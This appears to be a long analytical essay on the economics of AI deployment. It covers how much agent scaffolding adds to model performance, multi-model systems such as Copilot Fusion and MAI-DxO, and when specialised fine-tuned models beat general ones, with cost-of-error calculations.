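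Their point about contracts is sound as long as customers keep insisting on those terms. The comparison of gaps is less convincing, because Google's advantage was the amount of use it could learn from, and two models of similar quality can differ greatly in how much they are used. Friedman cites a 2025 estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. Menlo based this on a survey of about 500 decision-makers and a market model, so the figure is rough. Nolan reports that by July 2026 open models accounted for 29% of the traffic through a gateway run by the software company Vercel. Even if that share keeps growing, the makers of open models may learn little from it, because many customers run the models where the makers can't see how they are used.

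It also matters who finds out whether an answer was right. Google could see which search result people clicked, but a laboratory whose model estimates the cost of repairing a dent usually never sees the final bill, which arrives weeks later in the insurer's own system. A coding agent can run tests and learn within minutes whether its change worked. Individual programmers on Anthropic's consumer plans can also let the company train on their sessions. This may be why Garicano and Saa-Requejo name coding as a possible exception, where the laboratories could benefit from a learning curve. They think this is much less likely in machine-tool manufacturing, where firms keep full control of their data.

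Continual learning would make these contracts harder to write, because an agent that learns on the job uses the customer's content to improve itself. A laboratory could keep separate weights for each insurer, or offer one shared model that learns from all of them. Suppose the shared model would save the insurer $300,000 a year because it has learned from rare cases at 49 other insurers, but revealing what the insurer knows about padded bills would cost it $200,000 in lost advantage. The insurer should join if sharing its claims is the only way to get the model. But all 50 insurers would each do better still by using the shared model and keeping their own claims out of it.

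The laboratory would then have to make sharing a condition of access or pay for it. Companies are already pricing this sort of knowledge. In a proposed deal that Brown discusses, Google would pay $10 million for Spirit Airlines' business data, with identifying details removed. The data reportedly includes years of internal communications and operating records, and Google has said it could help train AI models.

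## How much performance comes from the software around the model

Records like Spirit's are of little use to a model unless the right page is in its input at the right moment. Scaffolding, the software around the model, finds the page, adds it to the input and acts on the model's output. Companies that build AI products often credit their scaffolding with much of a system's performance, but its measured contribution ranges from almost nothing to a great deal, depending on the test.

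### One bug, step by step

Suppose a bug in the insurer's claims program makes it subtract the deductible a second time whenever a claim reopens. The deductible is the part of the repair cost that the driver pays. A programmer types a one-line complaint into a coding agent and leaves it to work unattended.

The scaffolding starts by building a prompt from the complaint, general instructions, a list of tools and any notes the team keeps about the project. The program has 4,000 files, far too many to include, so the scaffolding may search for "deductible" to choose which files to include, or leave that choice to the model.

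To request a search, the model writes a tool call, which names the tool and the search term in a fixed format. The scaffolding runs the search, pastes the 31 matches into the conversation and calls the model again. The model requests three files and then proposes a change to one of them. The scaffolding checks that the agent has permission to edit that file and saves the change.

The scaffolding then runs the project's tests. Two fail because a monthly report relied on the old behaviour. The scaffolding passes the error messages to the model, which tries again. If the conversation outgrows the context window, the scaffolding replaces the older part with a summary, which can omit the reason for an earlier decision if it is done badly. The scaffolding also stops the attempt at a set limit, perhaps an hour or $10.

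Retrying can help a lot. If each attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). But a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the actual rate would probably be lower. The scaffolding also has to identify which attempt succeeded, and it can't do that from the tests unless one of them covers reopened claims.

The scaffolding may also divide the work among several agents. One agent fixes the bug, another looks for the same mistake in the home-insurance code, and a third reviews both changes. Each agent has its own context window, which leaves more room for files, but the reviewer has only the information the others pass on.

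### The same model in different software

A tester can measure what scaffolding adds by keeping the model fixed and changing the software. GitHub, the Microsoft company that makes the coding assistant Copilot, did this with four models. It ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in both Copilot's command-line agent and Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in both Copilot's agent and OpenAI's Codex. GitHub tested each pair on the same five benchmarks, with the same context size and reasoning effort.

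The agents solved about the same share of tasks whichever software they ran in. The differences were no larger than those between repeated runs of one system. Copilot's agent used fewer tokens in most pairings, but on one set of bug fixes it used 7% and 4% more than Codex.

GitHub was testing its own product, and on the smaller benchmarks it reported the best of five runs, which favors whichever system varies more. It also switched off some optional features to make the comparison fair, and those features may be part of why one agent outperforms another. But METR, which doesn't sell a coding agent, got a similar result in February 2026. It measures how long a task, in human working time, an agent can complete with a 50% success rate. On this measure, neither Claude Code with Opus 4.5 nor Codex with GPT-5 clearly beat METR's own, simpler scaffolding.

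Changing the model made a more visible difference. GitHub ran the same Copilot software with different models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Claude Opus solved the most tasks, and the GPT models solved somewhat fewer for much less money.

Comparisons of scaffolding can mislead if one system works longer than the other. The company behind Cursor tests models on tasks from its users' sessions. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 64.2% at its low effort setting, for $5.70 a task, and 72.9% at its maximum, for $18.02. More computation raised the same model's score by 8.7 points. Scaffolding that makes a model try three times will often seem better designed for the same reason.

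Improving the scaffolding matters much more when the starting point is crude. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues let a coding agent repeatedly rewrite its own scaffolding, and kept the versions that did well on tests. The agent's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50% with the same underlying model. Among other changes, the agent added better tools for viewing and editing files, and began producing several solutions and choosing between them. Commercial coding agents already had features like these, which probably explains why swapping one for another changes performance so little.

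### MAI-DxO and its five doctors

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is a system for diagnosing patients. In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test. The system has to ask questions and order medical tests, each with a price, before it commits to a diagnosis.

DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes a system in which one model plays five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and revises it as results come in. The second chooses up to three tests per round to distinguish between the leading diagnoses. The third argues against the conclusion the others are leaning toward. The fourth tracks the cost of tests and can veto an expensive one that would add little. The fifth checks that the reasoning is consistent and the test names are valid.

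One case was a patient who kept falling, bruised easily, had bleeding gums and was losing teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on the nerves, ordered a series of tests and gave a vague explanation involving several factors. With GPT-5 inside it, MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with hardly any fruit, and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy. DoNews also reports that when the researchers reviewed some of the cases, they found that GPT-5 and the older model o3 sometimes stuck to a first impression, the error the third doctor is there to catch.

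Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the difficult cases, compared with 36% for general physicians who could look things up. On more ordinary emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) notes that the study did not include specialists. In a real hospital, they would usually handle the difficult cases.

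Beating physicians shows that the whole system is good, but not which part of it deserves the credit. IT之家 reports that the study's own data attribute much of the improvement to stronger underlying models, with Microsoft's software adding to it. Yesil (2026), in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, reads the result the same way. An earlier paper from the project, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), tested older OpenAI models with and without the five doctors:

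| System | Correct diagnoses | Cost of tests and visits per case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, with attention to cost | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, set for maximum accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Replacing GPT-4o with o3, with no other change, raises accuracy by 29.3 points. Running o3 inside the cost-conscious version of the MAI-DxO scaffolding adds only 1.3 points, but it cuts the cost of diagnosis by 69%, because o3 on its own orders far too many tests. The most accurate version of MAI-DxO scores 6.9 points higher than o3 alone, though part of that gain may come from extra computation, since it runs several panels of simulated doctors and combines their answers.

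Fully separating the model's contribution from the scaffolding's would also require testing GPT-4o inside MAI-DxO, because the two gains may not be additive. Across all the models in the 2025 paper, the scaffolding raised accuracy by 11 points on average, more than it did for o3, apparently because weaker models benefit more from having their reasoning challenged.

### GitHub Copilot Fusion

Copilot Fusion, which GitHub (2026) released on 28 October, combines different companies' models instead of giving one model several roles. For each request, it hands the task to a single model or uses a "cascade" or a "critique". In a cascade, a cheaper model tries first, and a judge either accepts its answer or sends the task to a stronger model, which starts from scratch. In a critique, a second model reads the first one's answer and may ask for a revision. Combining models this way saves money and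 can in principle outperform every model in the group.

Suppose two models each solve 60 tasks in 100, but only 50 of those are the same tasks. At least one model is right on 70, so a judge that always picked the right answer when there was one would score 70. A judge that picked at random would score 60 on average, the same as either model alone. The value of combining models therefore depends on how often their mistakes differ and how well the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones. Programming suits this approach because tests can do some of the judging.

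Artificial Analysis' *GitHub Copilot Fusion orchestrates Anthropic and OpenAI models* (2026) reported an outside test of Fusion when it was released. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI systems, averages scores on three benchmarks: changing code, working in a terminal, and answering questions about a large body of code. Fusion at its maximum setting scored 60, two points behind Claude Code with Opus 5.5, but it cost $5.59 a task compared with $11.42 for Claude Code and used about half as many tokens.

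In November GitHub (2026) added models and announced a score of 71.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, 5.4 points ahead of both Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. The version of that benchmark in the Artificial Analysis index has 66 tasks, so a 5.4-point lead on it would be three or four tasks.

By early December Fusion was first in the index, according to 凤凰网's *GitHub Copilot Fusion登顶AI编程智能体榜，任务成本最高降67%* (2026). It scored 60, ahead of Gemini 4 Neon in Google's own coding agent at 59 and Fable 5.2 in Claude Code at 58. Fusion cost $4.13 a task, about a third of the $12.61 for Claude Code with Opus 5.5. It led on the terminal tasks but on neither of the other two benchmarks. Artificial Analysis had changed the index since October, so the two scores of 60 are not comparable.

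Nadella says that the gain comes from the system as a whole and not from any single model. He is probably right about the cost, but the published test changes both the combination of models and the software, since Fusion runs in Copilot's software and its rivals run in their own. The obvious control would be to run Opus 5.5 alone in Copilot's software. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* lists a comparison of harnesses as "coming soon". GitHub found earlier that Copilot's agent and Claude Code did about equally well with the same model, which suggests that the gain comes from combining models and not from the rest of the software, but that test used older models.

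Fusion's quality lead of one or two points is too small to show that combining models makes them more capable. Fusion also still needs other companies' frontier models for the hard tasks. The models it could call at release included Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

### When several agents do worse than one

Dividing work among agents often brings minimal gains on popular benchmarks, as Cemri, Pan and colleagues noted in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). To explain why, they collected more than 1,600 traces from seven systems in which agents take on roles such as programmer and tester, and sorted the failures into 14 kinds.

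Some failures came from the design, as when an agent ignored its instructions or repeated a finished step. Others came from poor communication, such as one agent not passing on information another needed. Weak checking caused others. In one system that wrote a chess program, the reviewing agent checked only that the code compiled, without running the program or testing it against the rules of chess. Adding agents doesn't cure these problems, just as adding staff doesn't cure them in human organisations.

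*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) made a more controlled comparison, testing single agents against four kinds of team in 180 configurations, with the same tools and token budget. On financial analysis, where agents could look into different questions at the same time, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent.

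The fixed budget explains part of this, because agents use tokens to tell each other what they have done, and in a long chain of steps they have fewer left for the work itself. Errors also spread. The paper estimates that they multiplied 17-fold when agents worked separately and nobody checked them, compared with about 4-fold under a coordinator.

The paper also found that teams of agents stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. If that threshold holds for newer models, most of today's multi-agent designs are used on tasks where a team no longer helps. But the threshold is a statistical estimate from four benchmarks and 2025 models, and a firm with money to spend can give a team a larger budget than one agent could use. For the insurer, a team makes sense for checking 40 body shops' price lists. Settling one claim looks like a job for a single agent with a good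 reviewer, because the price depends on the damage and the payment depends on the price.

### Which gains last

A newer model can make good scaffolding unnecessary within a year. In 2024, *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues) gave GPT-4 Turbo special commands for searching, viewing and editing code. The model fixed 18% of 300 real bugs with these commands, compared with 11% with an ordinary command line. The next year, the same team released mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of code and gives the model only the ordinary command line. With Claude Sonnet 4, it fixed 65% of the bugs in another selection from the same benchmark. The second selection was easier, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference. The team concluded that models no longer needed many of the special tools.

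Old scaffolding can also reduce performance. The software company Vercel had built an agent that used a set of specialised tools to answer employees' questions about company data. In December 2025 it reported that it had removed most of these tools and let Claude Opus 4.5 read the underlying files through a command line. The agent went from four correct answers on five test questions to all five, and took less than a third of the time. Five questions is a tiny test, but Vercel's explanation that the tools predetermined choices the model could now make better itself is plausible.

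Vercel added that this worked because its files already clearly defined what each piece of data meant. The model no longer needed the tools, but it still needed those definitions, which someone at the company had to write. The insurer's labour rates are also information that a model needs and the company has to supply.

Some general techniques have also kept working after a change of model. The scaffolding that *Darwin Gödel Machine* evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet also improved the results of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. MAI-DxO improved o3's results in 2025 and was still improving those of newer models in 2026, when GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 performed best with it.

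Fusion has needed repeated updates to keep up with new frontier models. GitHub's *Project HydraFusion* (2026) describes its predecessor, which matched or beat Opus 5 in September at a lower estimated cost. By late October the comparison was with Opus 5.5, and Fusion was two points behind. Fusion needed more models and further changes to reach first place. Its cost saving has been more consistent than its lead in quality. A system that can call any model is also easy to update, since each new frontier model can be added to the ones it calls.

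Scaffolding seems to last when it supplies information the model couldn't get by reasoning. However intelligent the model is, the only way to find out whether a program runs is to run it. Instructions that tell the model how to think are more likely to become obsolete, like the built-in knowledge in Sutton's examples. Robotwave's *Models Aren’t Moats* similarly argues that products whose only advantage was filling a temporary gap in what models could do will lose that advantage, while a product that gathers a customer's data and learns the unusual cases improves along with the model. The second claim is less certain, because a general agent with access to the same data might learn those cases just as well.

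### Who writes the scaffolding

The laboratories also write scaffolding, so even a large and lasting effect from it would not settle the argument in favour of local adaptation. Anthropic has Claude Code and Claude Cowork, and OpenAI has Codex. Robotwave cites an analysis of one version of Claude Code, which had about 512,000 lines. The analysis classed 98.4% of them as conventional software and 1.6% as logic for the AI's decisions. This shows that a laboratory is willing to do a great deal of ordinary engineering, although a count of lines doesn't measure what each line contributes.

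A laboratory can also train a model and its scaffolding together, so that the model learns the exact tools it will have. GitHub's tests found no sign that Claude Code has an advantage in the number of tasks solved with Claude models, although such training should give it one. The result is good news for outsiders who build coding agents. Both laboratories have also set up ventures that send engineers to fit the models to customers' work, so they don't intend to leave this local work to others.

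Microsoft designed both MAI-DxO and Copilot Fusion centrally, so they are not examples of local adaptation either. A hospital in Leeds would get the same five simulated doctors from MAI-DxO as one in Boston. Both systems are still evidence for part of Krier's case, that a bare model is not the whole product.

The insurer could measure how much of its system's advantage is local by running one model on 1,000 old claims in three ways. First, it would use a laboratory's standard agent with no access to the insurer's records. Next, it would give the same agent the labour rates, shop histories and house rules. Last, it would run the model in the insurer's custom software with the same records. If the three versions settled 50%, 80% and 85% of the claims correctly, 30 points would come from the insurer's information and only five from its engineering. The insurer would have a much stronger reason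 to guard its records than to keep paying for the custom software.

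## Specialised models against general ones, in quality and in cost

The insurer's test used the same model in all three versions. A fourth version could replace it with a smaller model fine-tuned on ten years of closed claims. Vendors have long promised that such specialised models will do a job better than general ones and for less money, but their promise of lower cost has held up better than their promise of higher quality.

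### The early specialists

In March 2023 the financial-data company Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion weights. Bloomberg trained it from scratch on some 700 billion tokens of text, about half of it financial, and it beat open models of similar size on financial tasks. Later that year, in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues ran OpenAI's general model GPT-4 on several of the same tests. GPT-4 correctly answered more than two thirds of the questions that required several steps of arithmetic on figures from company reports, against 43% for BloombergGPT. BloombergGPT was slightly better at identifying the names of people and companies in financial agreements.

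In medicine, a general model also beat a specialised one. Google had tuned one of its general models on medical questions to make Med-PaLM 2, which scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In November 2023, Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* that GPT-4 had reached 90.2% with no medical tuning. Their method, Medprompt, looked up practice questions similar to the one being asked and put them in the prompt, along with reasoning that GPT-4 had written for them earlier. GPT-4 then answered several times with the options in a different order, and Medprompt took the most common answer. The practice questions were medical, so GPT-4 did have specialised help, but it came through the prompt rather than through changes to the model's weights.

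Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, worked with OpenAI on a model trained on case law. Lawyers at large firms preferred its answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time. Four newer general models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, later beat the case-law model on Harvey's own benchmark, and Harvey scrapped it, according to Sacra's *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS*.

The 97% figure comes from *The Case for Specialized AI* (Chen and Burch, 2026), an investment firm's report. Chen and Burch say specialised models consistently outperform general ones in law, medicine and other fields. But general models had overtaken their two main examples, Harvey's scrapped model and Med-PaLM 2, well before the report came out in January 2026.

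Statistics offers one reason learning from everything can beat learning from one subject. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) favour specialised systems in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, but they present Stein's paradox as an argument against their position. Suppose the insurer wants to estimate the average repair bill at each of ten body shops from a small sample of bills. The obvious estimate for a shop is the average of its own sample. Stein showed that with three or more shops, pulling every estimate towards a common guess gives a smaller total error on average, whatever the true figures are.

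The usual formula multiplies each shop's distance from the guess by

1 − (k − 2)σ²/S,

where k is the number of shops, σ is the standard error of each sample average, and S is the sum of the squared distances from the guess. With ten shops, a standard error of $100 and S = 200,000, the factor is 1 − 80,000/200,000 = 0.6. If the common guess is $1,000, a shop whose sample averaged $1,200 gets an estimate of $1,120.

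But the guarantee covers the total error over all ten shops. An unusual shop may get a worse estimate than its own bills would have given, and a lower total error doesn't help a system that serves only that shop. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also point out that the theorem leaves out the cost of computing with all the data and assumes that the data are safe to pool, when some may be private and some may be planted to mislead.

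### Harvey's second attempt

Harvey went back to training its own model in 2026. Its *Tenet Research Preview* describes the model, Tenet, which began as Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Harvey prepared about 1,750 practice tasks. Each gave an agent a client's files and a short request like one a partner might send to a junior lawyer. The agent searched the files and wrote a memo or a contract, and another AI model graded the result against an average of about 50 yes-or-no criteria. Training reinforced the attempts that met more of the criteria, with a bonus for meeting them all. Harvey used no customer data, and the cases were a mixture of public and invented material, much of it written or checked by lawyers.

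The main test was Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, on which a piece of work passes only if it meets every criterion. Tenet passed 19.7% of the held-out tasks and the untuned Kimi K3 passed 10.8%, according to Fireworks AI, which ran the training with Harvey. The cost per task rose slightly, from $5.62 to $5.92. Harvey wrote the benchmark and gave its practice tasks the same form, so part of the gain may come from practice at this kind of test.

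Two outside benchmarks help address that worry. On contract negotiation, Tenet scored 55.5% against Kimi K3's 49.3%. On corporate law it scored 74.0% against 58.8%, but Harvey ran Tenet in its own software. The untuned Kimi K3 scores 67.5% in that software, according to Harvey's appendix, so 8.7 of the 15.2 points came from the software and 6.5 from the training.

Kimi K3 is a fair baseline for measuring what the training added, but a buyer needs to see how Tenet compares with the strongest general models. Harvey says Tenet placed second on its benchmark at launch. On 19 November, Google's general model Gemini 4 Argon led a later version of the same test, Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), with 27.1%. Vals AI does not list Tenet, and corrections to the tasks and software make the two versions hard to compare. Kimi K3 scores about two points higher on the new version. If Tenet gained as much,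 it would score about 22%, behind five general models.

So the familiar pattern may have repeated within months. But the training still helped, even though Harvey started with a much better model than it had for its first attempt. Earlier in 2026, Fireworks AI had tuned the older Kimi K2.6 on its own successful attempts at the benchmark, which raised it from 11 to 15 passes in 100. Harvey got a larger gain from Kimi K3, though with a more elaborate method. If such gains continue, Harvey can train each new open-weight model on its practice tasks and stay ahead of the untuned version. Whether it stays ahead of the best closed models depends on how far they lead open ones.

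Harvey did better against strong general models on narrower jobs such as document review, where a model fills in a table with answers and citations from up to 10,000 documents. A tuned version of the open-weight GLM-5.2 beat the strongest general models by 3.6 points on the answers and 12.1 on the citations, at about a tenth of the cost. Among other things, the tuned model learned to leave a cell empty when a question didn't apply to the document.

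In another experiment, closer to local adaptation, a model with 27 billion weights processed about 100 million tokens of one law firm's past cases in advance. It wrote about 1 million tokens of notes, and further training also stored what it had learned in its weights. It then found relevant precedents about as well as leading general models, which had to search the archive again for every query, at 90% lower cost per query. The firm and its cases were invented, so the result doesn't show how the method would perform on a real archive, where lawyers leave things out and misfile documents.

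### Medicine, code, customer service and finance

In diagnosis, the strongest recent result comes from MAI-DxO, which runs general models inside specialised software. Tuned models have done better at smaller medical tasks. Parsed, a company that tunes models for customers, reported in 2025 that its tuned version of Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B did 60% better than Claude Sonnet 4 at writing up clinical notes. Parsed did the scoring itself, and although Sonnet 4 was current at the time, Anthropic also sold a larger model.

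One coding example comes from Microsoft AI's *Don't rent a generic model. Tune your own*, which collects claims from customers who tuned its models. Woven by Toyota writes software for automated driving, which has to follow a strict coding standard. It says that in cases where frontier models' fixes had needed human rework, its tuned model produced a ready-to-use fix 44% of the time, for less than a tenth of the cost.

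The test includes only cases that the frontier models had failed, so it doesn't measure which model is better overall. Suppose the frontier models handle 800 of 1,000 cases and the tuned model handles 88 of the other 200. If the tuned model also fails on 200 of the 800, it handles 688 in all and is the worse model. It would still be valuable as a second attempt, since together they would handle 888.

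Optimizely, which sells software for testing websites, gives a more direct comparison. Tuning raised a Microsoft model's score from 66.1 to 83.6 on a benchmark of code for such tests. The tuned model beat OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about a fifteenth of the cost per successful result. AT&T and Alaska Airlines also report beating GPT-6.1 Sol, on network analysis and on classifying aircraft reports respectively. Sol was recent but belongs to OpenAI's cheaper line, so none of these customers showed that it had beaten OpenAI's best model. Microsoft's page gives no test sizes either.

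In customer service, a model may only have to decide which team should handle a message. Oumi, another company that sells tuning, reports that a small tuned Qwen model was up to 10% more accurate at this than GPT-5.4, for about a tenth of the cost. Oumi tried models with 0.8 to 9 billion weights and found that 4 billion gave the best trade-off. GPT-5.4 was a frontier model in early 2026 but is now several versions old.

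The case most relevant to local knowledge is a hedge fund that trained a model on how its own investment professionals work. It reported almost 30% fewer errors than frontier models made, at a fourteenth of the cost. CMS's *Small but mighty* (2026), a law firm's summary of a Financial Times article, suggests that this kind of advantage may last longer than earlier ones because it depends on judgment that frontier models cannot access. BloombergGPT was also trained on a private archive, but much of that archive resembled text that other companies could find elsewhere. The fund's professionals had to supply knowledge that existed only in their heads, and CMS asks whether employees will keep sharing it if they suspect the model will replace them.

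Most of these comparisons, apart from the investors' report, used a reasonably recent general model, which is an improvement on the comparisons from 2023 and 2024. But nearly all come from companies that sell tuning or have bought it, and companies seldom publish their failed projects. Tuned models succeeded mostly on short tasks with a definite right answer. General models probably lead on the long legal tasks.

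### Specialised systems from central laboratories

Central developers can build specialised models too. Google DeepMind built one for forecasting tropical storms, largely from public records of past weather. Its three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Michael Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compared it with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center through 6 September 2026. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well. The official forecasts are hard to beat because the center's forecasters can consult every model, including this one.

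A frontier laboratory built this specialised weather model, not a local weather office, and no chatbot has replaced it. The laboratory had the researchers and the computing power, and the atmosphere follows the same physics everywhere.

OpenAI has done something similar in law. *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) describes a version of the company's strongest model with settings, tools and context for legal work. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, a third version of the legal test, also checks each document for invented facts and gives no credit for work with a serious one. On it, the updated Astra for Law scored 20.8% at $7.33 a task, and the general GPT-6.2 Astra scored 15.0% at $6.35. The gap is about seven of the 120 tasks.

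Astra for Law, a specialised system, clearly outperformed a current frontier model, and the laboratory that makes the general model also sells the specialised one. Part of the difference may come from the index of legal sources that Astra for Law can search.

OpenAI also offers Astra for Law to legal software companies, including Harvey, to build on. Harvey uses GPT-6 Astra for drafting, according to OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Harvey's product already picks a model for each task, and Tenet is one more option. According to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*, Harvey has a commercial motive for adding Tenet, because every request it sends to OpenAI or Anthropic earns money for a company that could compete with it.

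### How much to spend on a better answer

Even if a general model is best, a firm may not want to pay for it. Nadella addresses this with the rule he borrowed from Stigler. In Stigler's simplest example, half the sellers ask $2 and half ask $3. A buyer who asks one seller expects to pay $2.50. Asking a second seller lowers the expected best price to $2.25, a third to $2.125 and a fourth to about $2.06. If each inquiry costs 10 cents, the third is worth making because it saves 12.5 cents, but the fourth saves only about 6 cents. A buyer who wants 100 items should ask more sellers, because each inquiry then saves 100 times as much.

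Nadella replaces Stigler's inquiries with intelligence, but the returns to a better model can grow, whereas Stigler's returns shrink with every inquiry. On Harvey's benchmark, a task has about 50 criteria, and missing any one of them fails the task. If a model met each criterion independently with probability q, it would pass q⁵⁰ of the tasks. Raising q from 95% to 97% would lift the pass rate from 8% to 22%, and raising it to 99% would lift the pass rate to 61%. In practice, mistakes cluster in the harder tasks, so Gemini 4 Argon, which meets 96.3% of the criteria, passes 27.1% of the tasks rather than the 15% the formula gives. Still, on long work that has to be entirely right, the last small improvement may be worth more than all the earlier ones.

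A buyer in Stigler's market also knows each seller's price, whereas a firm often can't tell whether a model's answer was right. The firm therefore has to measure success rates on its own cases before it can apply the rule.

### The cost of being wrong

With success rates in hand, the choice comes down to simple arithmetic. The expected cost of a task is the cost of running the model plus the probability of failure times the loss from a failure:

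expected cost = c + (1 − p)L,

where c is the running cost, p the success rate and L the loss. If the dearer model costs c₂ and succeeds with probability p₂, and the cheaper one costs c₁ and succeeds with probability p₁, the dearer one is the better buy when

L > (c₂ − c₁)/(p₂ − p₁).

In May 2026, Garicano and Saa-Requejo listed MiniMax M2.5, which they called the most used Chinese model, at $1.15 per million output tokens and Claude Opus 4.6 at $25. A task that takes 10,000 output tokens would cost about 1.2 cents with MiniMax and 25 cents with Claude. If MiniMax succeeded 94% of the time and Claude 97%, Claude would be worth the higher price once a failure cost more than $7.95, which is the $0.2385 price difference divided by the 0.03 difference in success rates.

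A 22-fold price difference is therefore a good reason to use the cheaper model for sorting emails, but it hardly matters for settling a $3,000 repair. GPT-6 Astra cost $50 per million output tokens at its launch in September, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra*. If we compare that with MiniMax's May price and assume the same success rates, the threshold rises to about $16.

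Token prices are only a rough guide, because models need very different numbers of tokens for the same work. On the Vals AI board, Claude Sonnet 5.5 used about 64 million tokens per legal task and GPT-6.2 Astra about 5 million. Cost per completed attempt is a better measure, and the legal tests provide it along with real success rates:

| Dearer option | Cheaper option | Extra cost per task | Extra tasks passed per 100 | Dearer option pays when a failure costs more than |
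|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenet | Kimi K3 | $0.30 | 8.9 | $3 |
| Astra for Law | GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.98 | 5.8 | $17 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | $4.43 | 3.9 | $114 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Muse Ember | $10.43 | 2.1 | $501 |

The rows come from three versions of the benchmark, so the pass rates are comparable only within a row. In the first two rows, the specialised option is more expensive, but it is cheap for what it adds. In the last row, Meta's Muse Ember passes 25% of tasks at $0.12 per task, and Gemini passes 27% at $10.55. The difference in pass rate is two or three tasks out of 120, which could easily be luck.

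None of these systems passes even a third of the tasks, so a lawyer has to check all of the work. The main loss from a failure is then the extra time needed to fix it. If the lawyer's time is valued at $400 an hour, Gemini is worth the extra money over Muse Ember provided that the measured gap is real and a fully correct draft saves the lawyer more than 75 minutes.

The formula leaves out the cost of making a specialised model. Harvey trained Tenet on about 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips for two months, or roughly 216,000 chip-hours. At an assumed $5 an hour, that comes to $1.1 million, not counting pay for the lawyers who prepared the cases. If each failure costs $100, Tenet is worth about $8.60 more per task than Kimi K3, so Harvey needs some 126,000 tasks to recover the $1.1 million. A company with many law firms as customers can reach that number before the next model arrives, but a single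 firm probably can't. It could tune a much smaller model for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, but large projects like Tenet make more financial sense for a vendor or a laboratory.

Open weights are not always free to use. The Next Web reports that Kimi K3's licence requires companies to make a separate agreement with Moonshot if they offer models as a service and have more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months. Harvey's revenue is running at more than $350 million a year, well above that threshold.

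### What Unilever has not published

Nadella's best example of a firm that cut its costs is Unilever, whose tuned open-weight models processed trade claims about as well as a frontier model. He does not say which models Unilever tuned, how they scored, how many claims the benchmark contained, or what the tuning cost. He also does not say how the cheaper models have done on new claims since Unilever deployed them.

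The missing scores matter more than the missing prices. Suppose "comparable" means that the cheaper model is right 94% of the time and the other model 97%, and that a wrongly settled claim costs Unilever $200. The cheaper model's extra errors would then cost an average of $6 per claim, while it saves perhaps 24 cents. If the scores are 96.9% and 97%, the extra errors would cost 20 cents per claim, and the tuning would roughly break even before counting the engineers' time. Nadella wants every AI system to deliver "a real-world outcome that can be concretely verified". A published count of claims that Unilever later had to correct would meet that standard.

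Unilever may have had other reasons. Nadella says the company kept control of the intellectual property, and a firm worried about revealing its know-how might accept a somewhat worse model to keep that control.

### Small models for agents

Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues at Nvidia argued for using small, cheap models in agents in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). They defined a small model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device quickly enough for one user, which in 2025 usually meant fewer than 10 billion weights. They argued that most of an agent's calls to a model are for narrow, repetitive tasks, such as picking a tool, filling in a form or summarising a page, and make little use of a general model's wider abilities. Running a model with 7 billion weights costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion.

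"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" proposes that a firm start with a large model, record its calls, group similar ones, and tune a small model for each group. The paper estimates that small models could take over between 40% and 70% of the calls in three open-source agents, but it did not test this in a trial.

A test by Amazon researchers seems to support the case for specialised models. A model with only 350 million weights, tuned to call other software, passed 77.6% of the tasks on the ToolBench benchmark, while ChatGPT passed 26%. But the ChatGPT result dates from 2023, so the comparison is weak evidence about today's frontier models.

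Belcak and colleagues also discuss objections to their view. A large model may understand language better even on narrow tasks, and it can recover when something unexpected happens during a routine call. A central provider can also keep its chips in use with requests from thousands of customers, which lowers the cost of each request.

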